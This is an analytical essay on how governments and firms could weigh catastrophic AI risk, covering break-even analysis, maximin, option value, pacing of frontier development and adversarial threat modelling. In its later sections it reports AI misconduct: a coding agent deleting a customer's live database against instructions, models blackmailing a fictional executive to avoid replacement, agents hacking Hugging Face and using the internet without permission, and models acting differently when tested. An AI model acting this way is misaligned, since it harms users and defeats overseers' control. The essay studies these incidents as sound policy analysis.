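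Officials can justify these policies without estimating extinction risk, though they would still have to decide how much to spend on each. A fourth group of policies, which includes encouraging companies to release powerful models openly, is harder to justify this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think open release spreads power and strengthens defenders, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend such measures, pursued cautiously and with a readiness to change course. This makes sense only if uncontrollable AI is unlikely enough, or if there will be enough warning to change course, so the recommendation relies on a probability estimate that they have not stated.

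Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintains that AI will affect the world much as earlier technologies did unless there is a break in its development, such as AI systems building better AI systems. He says we should take that possibility seriously. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premises of this view, including the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could keep it in check without first making its goals safe.

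### Scenario writers and underwriters

Forecasters have to picture an "AI catastrophe" before they can estimate its probability, and they may picture different things. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues consider this the deeper problem in *Dark Speculation* (2025). For most dangers, analysts at least have a list of what can go wrong. For example, a new drug may damage the liver, and doctors know what liver damage looks like. Nobody has a complete list for AI, and people tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened.

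Carpenter and colleagues take their solution from terrorism insurance. An American government program sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and the description specifies the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on a Tuesday) and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent institution to write similar scenarios about AI. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 riders.

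An agency writes a scenario and passes it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the resulting expected annual loss to its running total for all scenarios, publishes the scenario and the estimate, and starts on the next scenario.

Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario to happen once in 1,000 years and to cost $500 billion, which adds $500 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who studied only past events and had a 20% chance of thinking of this scenario unprompted would, on average, count $100 million of that and miss $400 million.

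Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters because a vivid story makes its events seem likely. The writers' job is to imagine something terrible in convincing detail. Underwriters who did not help write the story can accept that the loss would be enormous and still decide that the event will almost never happen. The separation therefore guards against worst-case thinking as well as complacency. It fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, and a single exaggerated scenario could then lead a regulator to stop a useful technology.

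The model assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, but nobody can check their estimates because the catastrophes haven't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing reference classes applies to underwriters as much as to superforecasters. Each added detail also makes a scenario easier to price but less likely, and the chance of a specific bomb going off on a specific corner is practically zero. The underwriters therefore have to price the whole family of attacks that the scenario represents, and if two families overlap, they will count some losses twice.

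Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. Analysts will fail to imagine some catastrophes, and a long list of scenarios may make them forget this. The model treats disasters as independent, although a power grid failure could also bring down transport and banks. It also requires the average loss to be finite, which excludes the loss distributions with the fattest tails. An AI system with harmful goals could read the published scenarios and choose something that isn't in them, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

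### When the calculation itself is wrong

A risk estimate can also fail because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why this matters most when the estimate is tiny. The chance of a disaster is

P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the safety calculation. Suppose engineers calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Careful calculations are occasionally wrong, so suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this one is, and that the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 10,000. The second half of the formula comes to one in ten million, a hundred times the engineers' figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that they made a mistake, and checking their work would do more for safety than another decimal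 place.

The same correction can also lower a high estimate, so allowing for error pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. If someone puts the risk from AI at 10%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and that the true risk is only 1%, the combined estimate is 7.3%.

This is a problem for anyone who calls the risk negligible. Suppose Newport is 95% likely to be right that nobody will build uncontrollable AI in the coming decades, and that the chance of extinction is 5% if he is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.25%, the low figure for AI experts in the tournament. For the risk to be one in a million, with the same 5%, he would have to be 99.998% likely to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the chance that the model itself is mistaken. Both reassuring and alarming estimates therefore depend partly on a guess.

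### Break-even points and ranges

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the example of pressing a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, when nobody would act on the answer.

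Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty invalid because people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think an attack that day is very unlikely, even if they say they can't estimate the probability. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) applies this argument to government. Phillips-Robins adds that people whose probabilities are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens. If you pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, you are certain to lose 20 cents. Unlike a gambler, who can decline a bet, an official has to choose, because doing nothing is also a policy.

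Sunstein, the legal scholar who described probability neglect, replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is right that an implied probability may not reflect any knowledge of the odds, but it can still expose a bad decision. A government that turns down the $10 billion research program is acting as if the program would lower the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 330,000, and voters can ask whether officials believe that.

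A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they know nothing about where in that range the benefits fall. The AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12%, spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, amounts to between 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 610 a year. The $75 billion program that removes 45% of the risk breaks even at 1 in 20,000, so its benefits exceed its cost over most of the range but not at the bottom. A program with the same effect at a tenth of the cost would be worthwhile across the whole range.

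The effect of the spending needs a range too. If the $75 billion might remove anything from 4.5% to 45% of the risk, the break-even point could be as high as 1 in 2,000 a year. In that case, the experts' median of about 1 in 2,600 would no longer justify the spending. When the estimates of risk and effect are both this uncertain, break-even analysis can justify cheap measures but can't show whether expensive ones are worthwhile.

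### Maximin

Some philosophers would drop probabilities altogether at this point and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Stephen Gardiner's example, under option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and under option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Being shot is worse than a slap on the wrist, so B is the maximin choice.

Knowing the probabilities could change the answer. If you value your life at $10 million and B is nearly certain to pay its $50, A is the better bet when the chance of being shot is below 1 in 200,000. At 1 in 10 million, the average loss from being shot is $1, while the extra prize is $50. Gardiner's example is persuasive because it leaves out the odds, and a person who knew nothing about them would be foolish to choose A for an extra $50.

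The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only in special circumstances. He named three conditions:

- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Under Gardiner's precautionary principle, society should take precautions against the worst case when all these conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein thinks the worry about crops and Elster's similar argument against nuclear power now look badly out of date. This suggests that people can easily believe the conditions hold when they don't.

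### Rawls's conditions and AI

The condition about probabilities is only partly met. People disagree widely about the risk from AI, but hardly anyone who has studied it would defend 90% and one in a billion as equally reasonable. Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face complete ignorance and can usually give at least a range of probabilities. But he treats AI as a possible exception, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20% and 40% as the chance of horrific harm within 50 years.

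Rawls's condition that people care little for further gains is much harder to meet with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats his earlier suggestion that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, but many people who fear AI also expect large benefits. In Jones's model, people who already live comfortably may gain little from more wealth, so the condition can come close to holding for them. It fails when the gain is a longer life, and for anyone who is poor or seriously ill now.

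How much people would give up also depends on the precaution. A permanent ban on advanced AI would sacrifice all its benefits, while a safety test that delayed each new model by a month would sacrifice almost none. Gardiner's principle can therefore support the test without supporting the ban. Sunstein objects that this makes the principle trivial, since everyone agrees that society should remove a possible catastrophe when it would give up almost nothing to do so. The real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices.

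Extinction meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But maximin also requires an option that avoids such outcomes, and there may not be one. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could fail, and a world without AI could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If extinction is possible under every policy, every policy has the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another. Phillips-Robins makes this objection about pandemics, where various policies would help but none would rule out disaster.

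Tokson uses maximin to defend SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required basic safety measures from the developers of the most advanced models. He argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He overlooks that maximin ranks options only by their worst case. Safety measures might make a catastrophe less likely, but the worst case would be as bad as before. His argument is good, but it depends on probabilities, so it is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to maximin.

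Sunstein's most practical objection to maximin is that there are many possible catastrophes. If removing each of twenty would cost 5% of national income, a society that followed the rule would have nothing left for ordinary dangers, including those that are 90% likely to happen. He still defends maximin against economists who say it requires infinite risk aversion, because that charge assumes that people know the odds. He would use the rule when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding that outcome doesn't mean giving up a great deal. He accepts that society may then take too many precautions.

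The same weaknesses affect legal versions of the idea. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, because the risk of extinction is not zero and the harm would be irreversible. Nearly every major technology carries some risk above zero, so a state cannot use this argument to decide how strict its rules should be, or what to do when the precaution is itself dangerous.

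### Weighing the best case against the worst

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, offers a compromise that takes account of the gains. Officials choose the worst case and the best case that are plausible enough to consider, and then a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 that represents their pessimism. The cost of doing nothing is

α × (harm in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (harm in the best case)

with a benefit counted as negative harm. When α is 1, this is maximin. When α is 0, only the best case matters.

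Farber applies the formula to climate change. He takes the collapse of the world economy as the worst case and a $1 trillion benefit from warming as the best, and sets α at a very optimistic 0.01. He calculates that doing nothing would still cost about $9 trillion, but he treats 10^16 dollars as $1 quadrillion when it is $10 quadrillion. The corrected cost is about $99 trillion. He concludes that climate change warrants heavy precautions, and the correction doesn't change that. For nanotechnology, where the best case includes new cancer treatments and clean water for everyone, he recommends safety research and limits on public exposure but would not block development.

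AI resembles nanotechnology in this respect, but the stakes are far larger. Suppose the worst case is the $80 quadrillion loss from extinction, which counts only people alive today. Suppose that in the best case AI halves the world's death rate for 50 years, saving about 1.55 billion lives, worth $15.5 quadrillion at $10 million each. Going ahead then has a positive value if α is below about 16% and a negative value above that. An official who picks 5% and one who picks 30% will reach opposite decisions, just as they would if these were their estimates of the risk.

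So α plays much the same role in the decision as the probability it was supposed to replace. Farber's method is more open, though, because experts can't hide the choice of α in a technical model. A politician can understand a question about how pessimistic to be and has to answer for the choice.

### Changing the official rules

Agencies sometimes leave a danger out of their analysis when they can't quantify it. According to Farber, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental reviews because it could not quantify the risk. In effect, it treated the unknown probability as zero, which is the opposite mistake from worst-case thinking. Phillips-Robins found no public cost-benefit assessment in which a regulator valued controlling misaligned AI or preventing bioterrorism.

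He proposes changing Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how federal agencies calculate the costs and benefits of new rules. Agencies would have to quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible, allow for fat tails, and also explain in words why a policy makes sense. The written explanation would be most necessary when the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss, because a few doubtful figures could determine that result. Under separate principles, agencies would not ignore a danger merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. He also wants the president to order agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates and proposals for reducing them.

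Phillips-Robins rejected the precautionary principle for this role. A regulator who follows it knows that something should be done about pandemics or AI, but not which measures to choose or how much to spend on them. Farber would have the White House set standard values of α, so that agencies could not treat similar dangers with very different degrees of caution.

Either reform would make agencies state their assumptions before they act. For a rule requiring safety tests of new AI models, an agency could publish how much the tests would have to reduce risk to justify their cost, the range of expert estimates, and its reasons for thinking the tests would catch a dangerous system. Critics could then dispute each of these separately, which they can't do when an agency calls the risk unquantifiable and leaves it out of the analysis.

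## Failures that cannot be repeated or undone

An agency that estimates how many lives a new seat belt rule will save can check its estimate against a few years of road accident data. An estimate of extinction risk cannot be checked this way, because only extinction could prove it too low.

### What repetition provides

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 5% chance a year of a $2 million data breach, and the breaches are independent. About 50 firms will have a breach each year, and the number will rarely fall below 36 or rise above 64. Anyone who estimated the chance at 1% would expect ten breaches and discover the mistake within a year. The firms' combined annual losses will be close to $100 million, which they can budget for. When investigators find out how an attacker broke into one firm, the other 999 can fix the same vulnerability.

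Doctors learn in much the same way. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, list drugs whose dangers emerged only after patients had taken them. One was thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, but doctors could stop prescribing it. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local harms that people can estimate from past data, and they consider nuclear power closer to this group than genetically modified crops are. They object to using it for risks of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. People usually prepare for a disaster after suffering one, which is too late if the disaster is ruinous.

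Ruin also makes averages misleading. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling each bet, otherwise loses it, and stakes everything ten times in a row. The average result is more than six times the original stake, yet 99.4% of such gamblers end up with nothing. A gambler who staked a small part of the money each time could expect to come out ahead. A firm facing data breaches is like this second gambler because no single breach takes everything, but humanity can't spread the risk of extinction in the same way.

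### Ruin under repeated exposure

If an activity carries a chance p of ruin each time, and people do it n times, the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 1% a year therefore reaches 63% over a century:

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Taleb and his co-authors argue that people deceive themselves by calling such risks "one-off". If taking the risk once is reasonable, taking it again is also reasonable, and someone who keeps taking it is eventually ruined. AI development fits this description fairly well. Suppose six companies each release two models a year, and each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every company can say that its next release is almost certainly safe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten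 years is about 11%. A regulator who judges each release separately could approve all 120 without ever deciding that an 11% risk was acceptable.

They go too far when they conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the cumulative chance of ruin would take about 6,900 years to reach one half. Humanity faces other dangers in that time, and a technology that carries this risk might protect it from some of them. Acting as if ruin were certain today is the same mistake as setting p at 1.

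The formula also assumes that the annual risk stays constant, but its trend can matter much more than its starting point. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 14%. If it starts at only 0.01% a year and doubles every decade, the cumulative risk reaches 77% within a century.

No one knows p, either. Suppose a technology is equally likely to carry a yearly risk of 2% or no risk at all. The average risk in the first year is 1%. A constant yearly risk of 1% would give a 63% risk over a century, but here the risk is 43%, because each year of survival makes it more likely that the technology is harmless.

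Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of dice with a set probability of disaster, as people often imagine. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He is right that the risk can change, but it won't necessarily fall. The same essay describes AI surpassing people in one field after another, which could raise the risk faster than better safeguards reduce it.

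### What it is worth to wait

The basic cost-benefit test compares acting with not acting, but leaves out the option of waiting and deciding later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but can't restore the wilderness after developing it. If people will soon know more about what the wilderness is worth, developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, a loss the basic test leaves out.

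Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for a risk-neutral planner, so it is a reason for caution even without a dislike of large risks.

Suppose a new technology would pay 100 a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it will instead cause an irreversible loss of 5,000. Waiting a year gives up one payment of 100:

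| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 1,000 | −5,000 | 400 |
| Wait, and any danger is detected | 900 | 0 | 810 |
| Wait, and nothing is learned | 900 | −5,000 | 310 |

Going ahead now is worth 400 on average, so it passes the cost-benefit test. Waiting is worth more than twice as much if a year of research is certain to expose the danger. If the research has no chance of detecting the danger, waiting loses 90 on average, because there is a 90% chance of missing one payment of 100. Certain detection adds 500 before that loss is subtracted, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of detecting a real danger is at least 90/500, or 18%.

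False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If the research would catch half of all dangerous technologies, waiting is worth 560, but its value falls below 400 if the research would also lead people to abandon more than about one in five safe technologies.

Waiting is much less attractive when people can undo a failure. If they could switch the technology off as soon as it did harm, and the loss were 200 instead of 5,000, going ahead now would be worth 880. Waiting a year would be worth only 810, even with perfect detection.

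Delaying AI may mean that people it could have saved die. If AI would halve the world's death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points, counting only people alive today. Someone who puts that risk at 10% should therefore wait if a year of research has at least a 4% chance of finding and preventing the danger. At a risk of 1%, the research would need a 40% chance. At 0.1%, the delay would not be worthwhile even if the research were certain to succeed.

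Cass Sunstein defends maximin only in special cases but gives option value a much wider role. In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argues that governments should be willing to pay to keep their options open when a harm may be irreversible. He also warns that irreversibility is everywhere, since deaths can't be undone and money spent on an unnecessary precaution can't be recovered. The risk of irreversible harm from AI therefore can't settle whether to delay it, because delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure.

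### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous, and some industries that adopt it won't be able to go back. People learn about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as the danger looks less likely. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the harm.

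Their most surprising result is that faster progress in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, a fast-improving one will soon be able to do far more harm to industries that can't give it up.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that people may learn very little just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, also from 2024, he assumes that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI. This assumption generally favors faster adoption, because regulators find problems sooner, and it does so more strongly if people can reverse the adoption later.

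The example above shows when Gans is right. Suppose people use the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year, earning 10. If the technology is dangerous, the trial causes a tenth of the damage, or 500, and they shut it down. The trial is worth 769 on average, far more than going ahead at full scale and almost as much as waiting for perfect detection. But if the trial can cause the full loss of 5,000, it is worth only 319, less than going ahead at once. Limited use is therefore a good way to learn about biased hiring software or unreliable medical advice, but a poor way to learn whether an AI system would permanently escape human control.

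What people can learn also changes over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers existing models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This view suits him, since his company spent the intervening years building more powerful models, but he is right that a pause is worth little when there is nothing useful to study.

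### The first critical try

Research on existing models helps only if its results still hold for more dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks developers can't rely on the usual cycle of failure and repair when they move to those models. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong, because they won't get another attempt.

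Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by dividing history into "Before" and "After" an AI becomes powerful enough to kill its makers. Until then, its makers can survive their mistakes and study them. People have to test their methods for controlling AI Before, but those methods have to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it is in space.

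They expect the methods to fail for three reasons. A more capable AI has options that weaker ones lacked, so its developers haven't seen how it behaves when it has them. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. Finally, developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, so they can't calculate in advance how a system will behave in new conditions, whereas engineers can do this for much of a probe.

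Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2022 essay in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that developers won't be able to recover from some failures, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments by building weaker systems, provoking the failures they fear, and seeing which methods prevent those failures.

The history of spaceflight supports both men. NASA landed people on the Moon at the first attempt in 1969, two months after flying a crew to within about 15 kilometers of the surface. Thirty years later it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used pounds of force and another expected metric units. Rehearsal can make a first attempt succeed, but even an organization with decades of experience can miss a simple mistake. NASA also understood gravity and rocket engines far better than anyone understands what goes on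 inside a large AI model, so the Moon landing is an optimistic comparison for AI.

The boundary between Before and After also depends on how strong the world's defenses are. An AI that could overwhelm today's defenses might fail against defenses that other AI systems had helped to strengthen. If progress comes in small steps, the last system that people tested safely will closely resemble the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky's argument would be much stronger if progress came in large jumps, because the tests would then have been on a very different system.

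### Have milder failures given warning?

In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Bruce Schneier concluded that people would see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines would appear long before any truly dangerous ones, and that "really grumpy" and "quite annoying" machines would appear even earlier. Schneier repeated the passage in 2023.

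Several milder failures have since occurred. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. The customer recovered the data, and Replit began separating its agents' development databases from live ones, following the ordinary cycle of failure and repair. The same summer, Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Such warnings are especially valuable because nobody has to be harmed to get them.

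The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was more serious because it happened in the real world and nobody had asked for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. There had been earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm in late June. The staff on duty investigated the alarm and decided that the test could continue.

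A mild failure can reassure people, as happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals on several earlier flights, but managers came to regard the damage as acceptable because those flights had returned safely.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the 2026 incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. OpenAI also added monitoring tools that alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and automatically pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. These tools partly address the mistake of late June. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive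 controls still seemed to be missing.

So far Schneier and Brooks have been right that milder failures come first, but it is less clear that they come "long before" the dangerous ones. Amodei notes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned, more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, companies have only months to learn from the incident, while aviation regulators have had decades to learn from accidents.

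These incidents don't refute Yudkowsky either. They all happened Before, to systems that could not have killed everyone, and the fixes have not been tested on one that could. But the incidents offer a chance to see whether fixes last. It will be evidence for Christiano's view if the fixes that companies made in 2026 still work on much more capable models in 2027, and for Yudkowsky's if each new generation gets around the previous fixes.

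Waiting for a clearer warning is itself risky. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes plans under which companies would stop only when they could no longer convince auditors that a model was safe. He compares this to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is might find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

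### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was to run from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

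Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous AI capabilities by much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is low because Anthropic stopped only one part of its research.

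A delay this short also needs only a small benefit to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI would halve the death rate, postponing it by two and a half days would lead to about 210,000 more deaths. The delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 38,000. Anthropic also gets six weeks to improve its security before there is a new model to steal, so the benefit doesn't depend only on those two or three days. In terms of the earlier example, Anthropic gives up very little income and may still learn something useful.

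It is harder for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic will learn enough. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a pretense. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing what it had fixed by January and how it had tested the fixes.

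Amodei also promised an experiment that may matter more. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies these rules to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on a single model of how quickly AI can improve itself, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

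Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development are hopelessly small. He compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the proposals amount to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He is right if catastrophe is close and nobody can tell how close while development continues. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, and he believes making the risk very small would take many years.

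In the example of the 18% threshold, the only decision maker lost just a year's income by waiting. A company in a race may also lose its influence over what happens next. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented figures: if AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when a careless one does, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone. This argument is open to abuse because every company can believe it is the careful one.

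The objection would be much weaker if all the companies waited together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the tools to slow the whole industry don't yet exist. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Such tools would have option value even if nobody ever used them. They would also take time to build, so a government that waited for proof of danger before starting might not have them when it needed them.

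## When the threat searches for weaknesses

Extra time to test AI systems helps little if the tests measure the wrong thing. Suppose that one input in a million makes a system fail dangerously. If people send it 1,000 random inputs a day, it will fail about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. But a program that sends it 1,000 random inputs a second will send a million in about 17 minutes, with a 63% chance of causing the failure. The three-year figure therefore depends on how people use the system as well as on the system itself.

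A search that learns from its results is faster still. A lock with a six-digit code also has a failure rate of one in a million against random guesses. If the lock reveals after each guess how many leading digits are right, an intruder needs at most 60 guesses, ten for each digit. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on what AI safety can learn from computer security, describes a practical version of this attack. Some programs check a password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake, so a slightly slower refusal shows that more of the leading characters are right. In the essay's example, the designer has put the computer in a fortress and proved that the program only answers yes or no. The proof is correct but doesn't cover how long the answers take.

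### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts argued about this problem after September 11. The Department of Homeland Security sometimes added scores that it should have multiplied, but multiplying them can also mislead. The usual formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. This is the expected loss from the basic test, with the probability p split into two parts.

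The formula works well for natural disasters. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), analysts used it to forecast floods on the Thames as early as the nineteenth century. A levee doesn't change the weather, so engineers can estimate the chance of a storm separately from the chance that the levee holds. But the council concluded that the formula is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a change in one of the three factors can alter the others.

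Suppose an attack on one train station would succeed 80% of the time and an attack on another 20% of the time. The average vulnerability is 50%, which is the right figure if attackers choose a station at random, but if they always choose the weaker one, the right figure is 80%. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists the neglect of such correlations between threat and vulnerability among the formula's faults. Cox also says that analysts can't simply sum risks estimated this way, or use the scores to find the best way to divide a budget.

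Attackers may also use the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker might try whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even one chosen at random.

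Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, terrorists can attack port A, with a 30% chance of success, or port B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can afford to protect one port heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would reduce them to 200,000 at either port. Port B looks like the obvious target, so the usual analysis puts all the protection there. But suppose the terrorists can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. On Brown and Cox's figures, the expected deaths are:

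| Protection | Terrorists can't check B | Terrorists can check B |
|---|---|---|
| All at port B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between the ports | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the protection saves an average of 36,000 more lives if the terrorists can check, but 60,000 fewer if they can't. Splitting is the better choice when the chance that they can check is more than 62.5%. The defender can still compare costs and benefits, but needs an estimate of that chance to do so.

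Brown and Cox doubt that anyone can supply that probability. They recommend listing the plausible possibilities and choosing the defense whose highest expected loss across them is smallest, which here means splitting. This resembles maximin, except that it averages losses within each possibility and ignores implausible ones.

In their own example, very well-informed attackers are more dangerous, which contradicts their suggestion that such attackers may be less dangerous because they abandon plans that would fail. Terrorists who can check both ports attack only 72% of the time, but all their attacks succeed, while those who can check neither port always attack and succeed 60% of the time.

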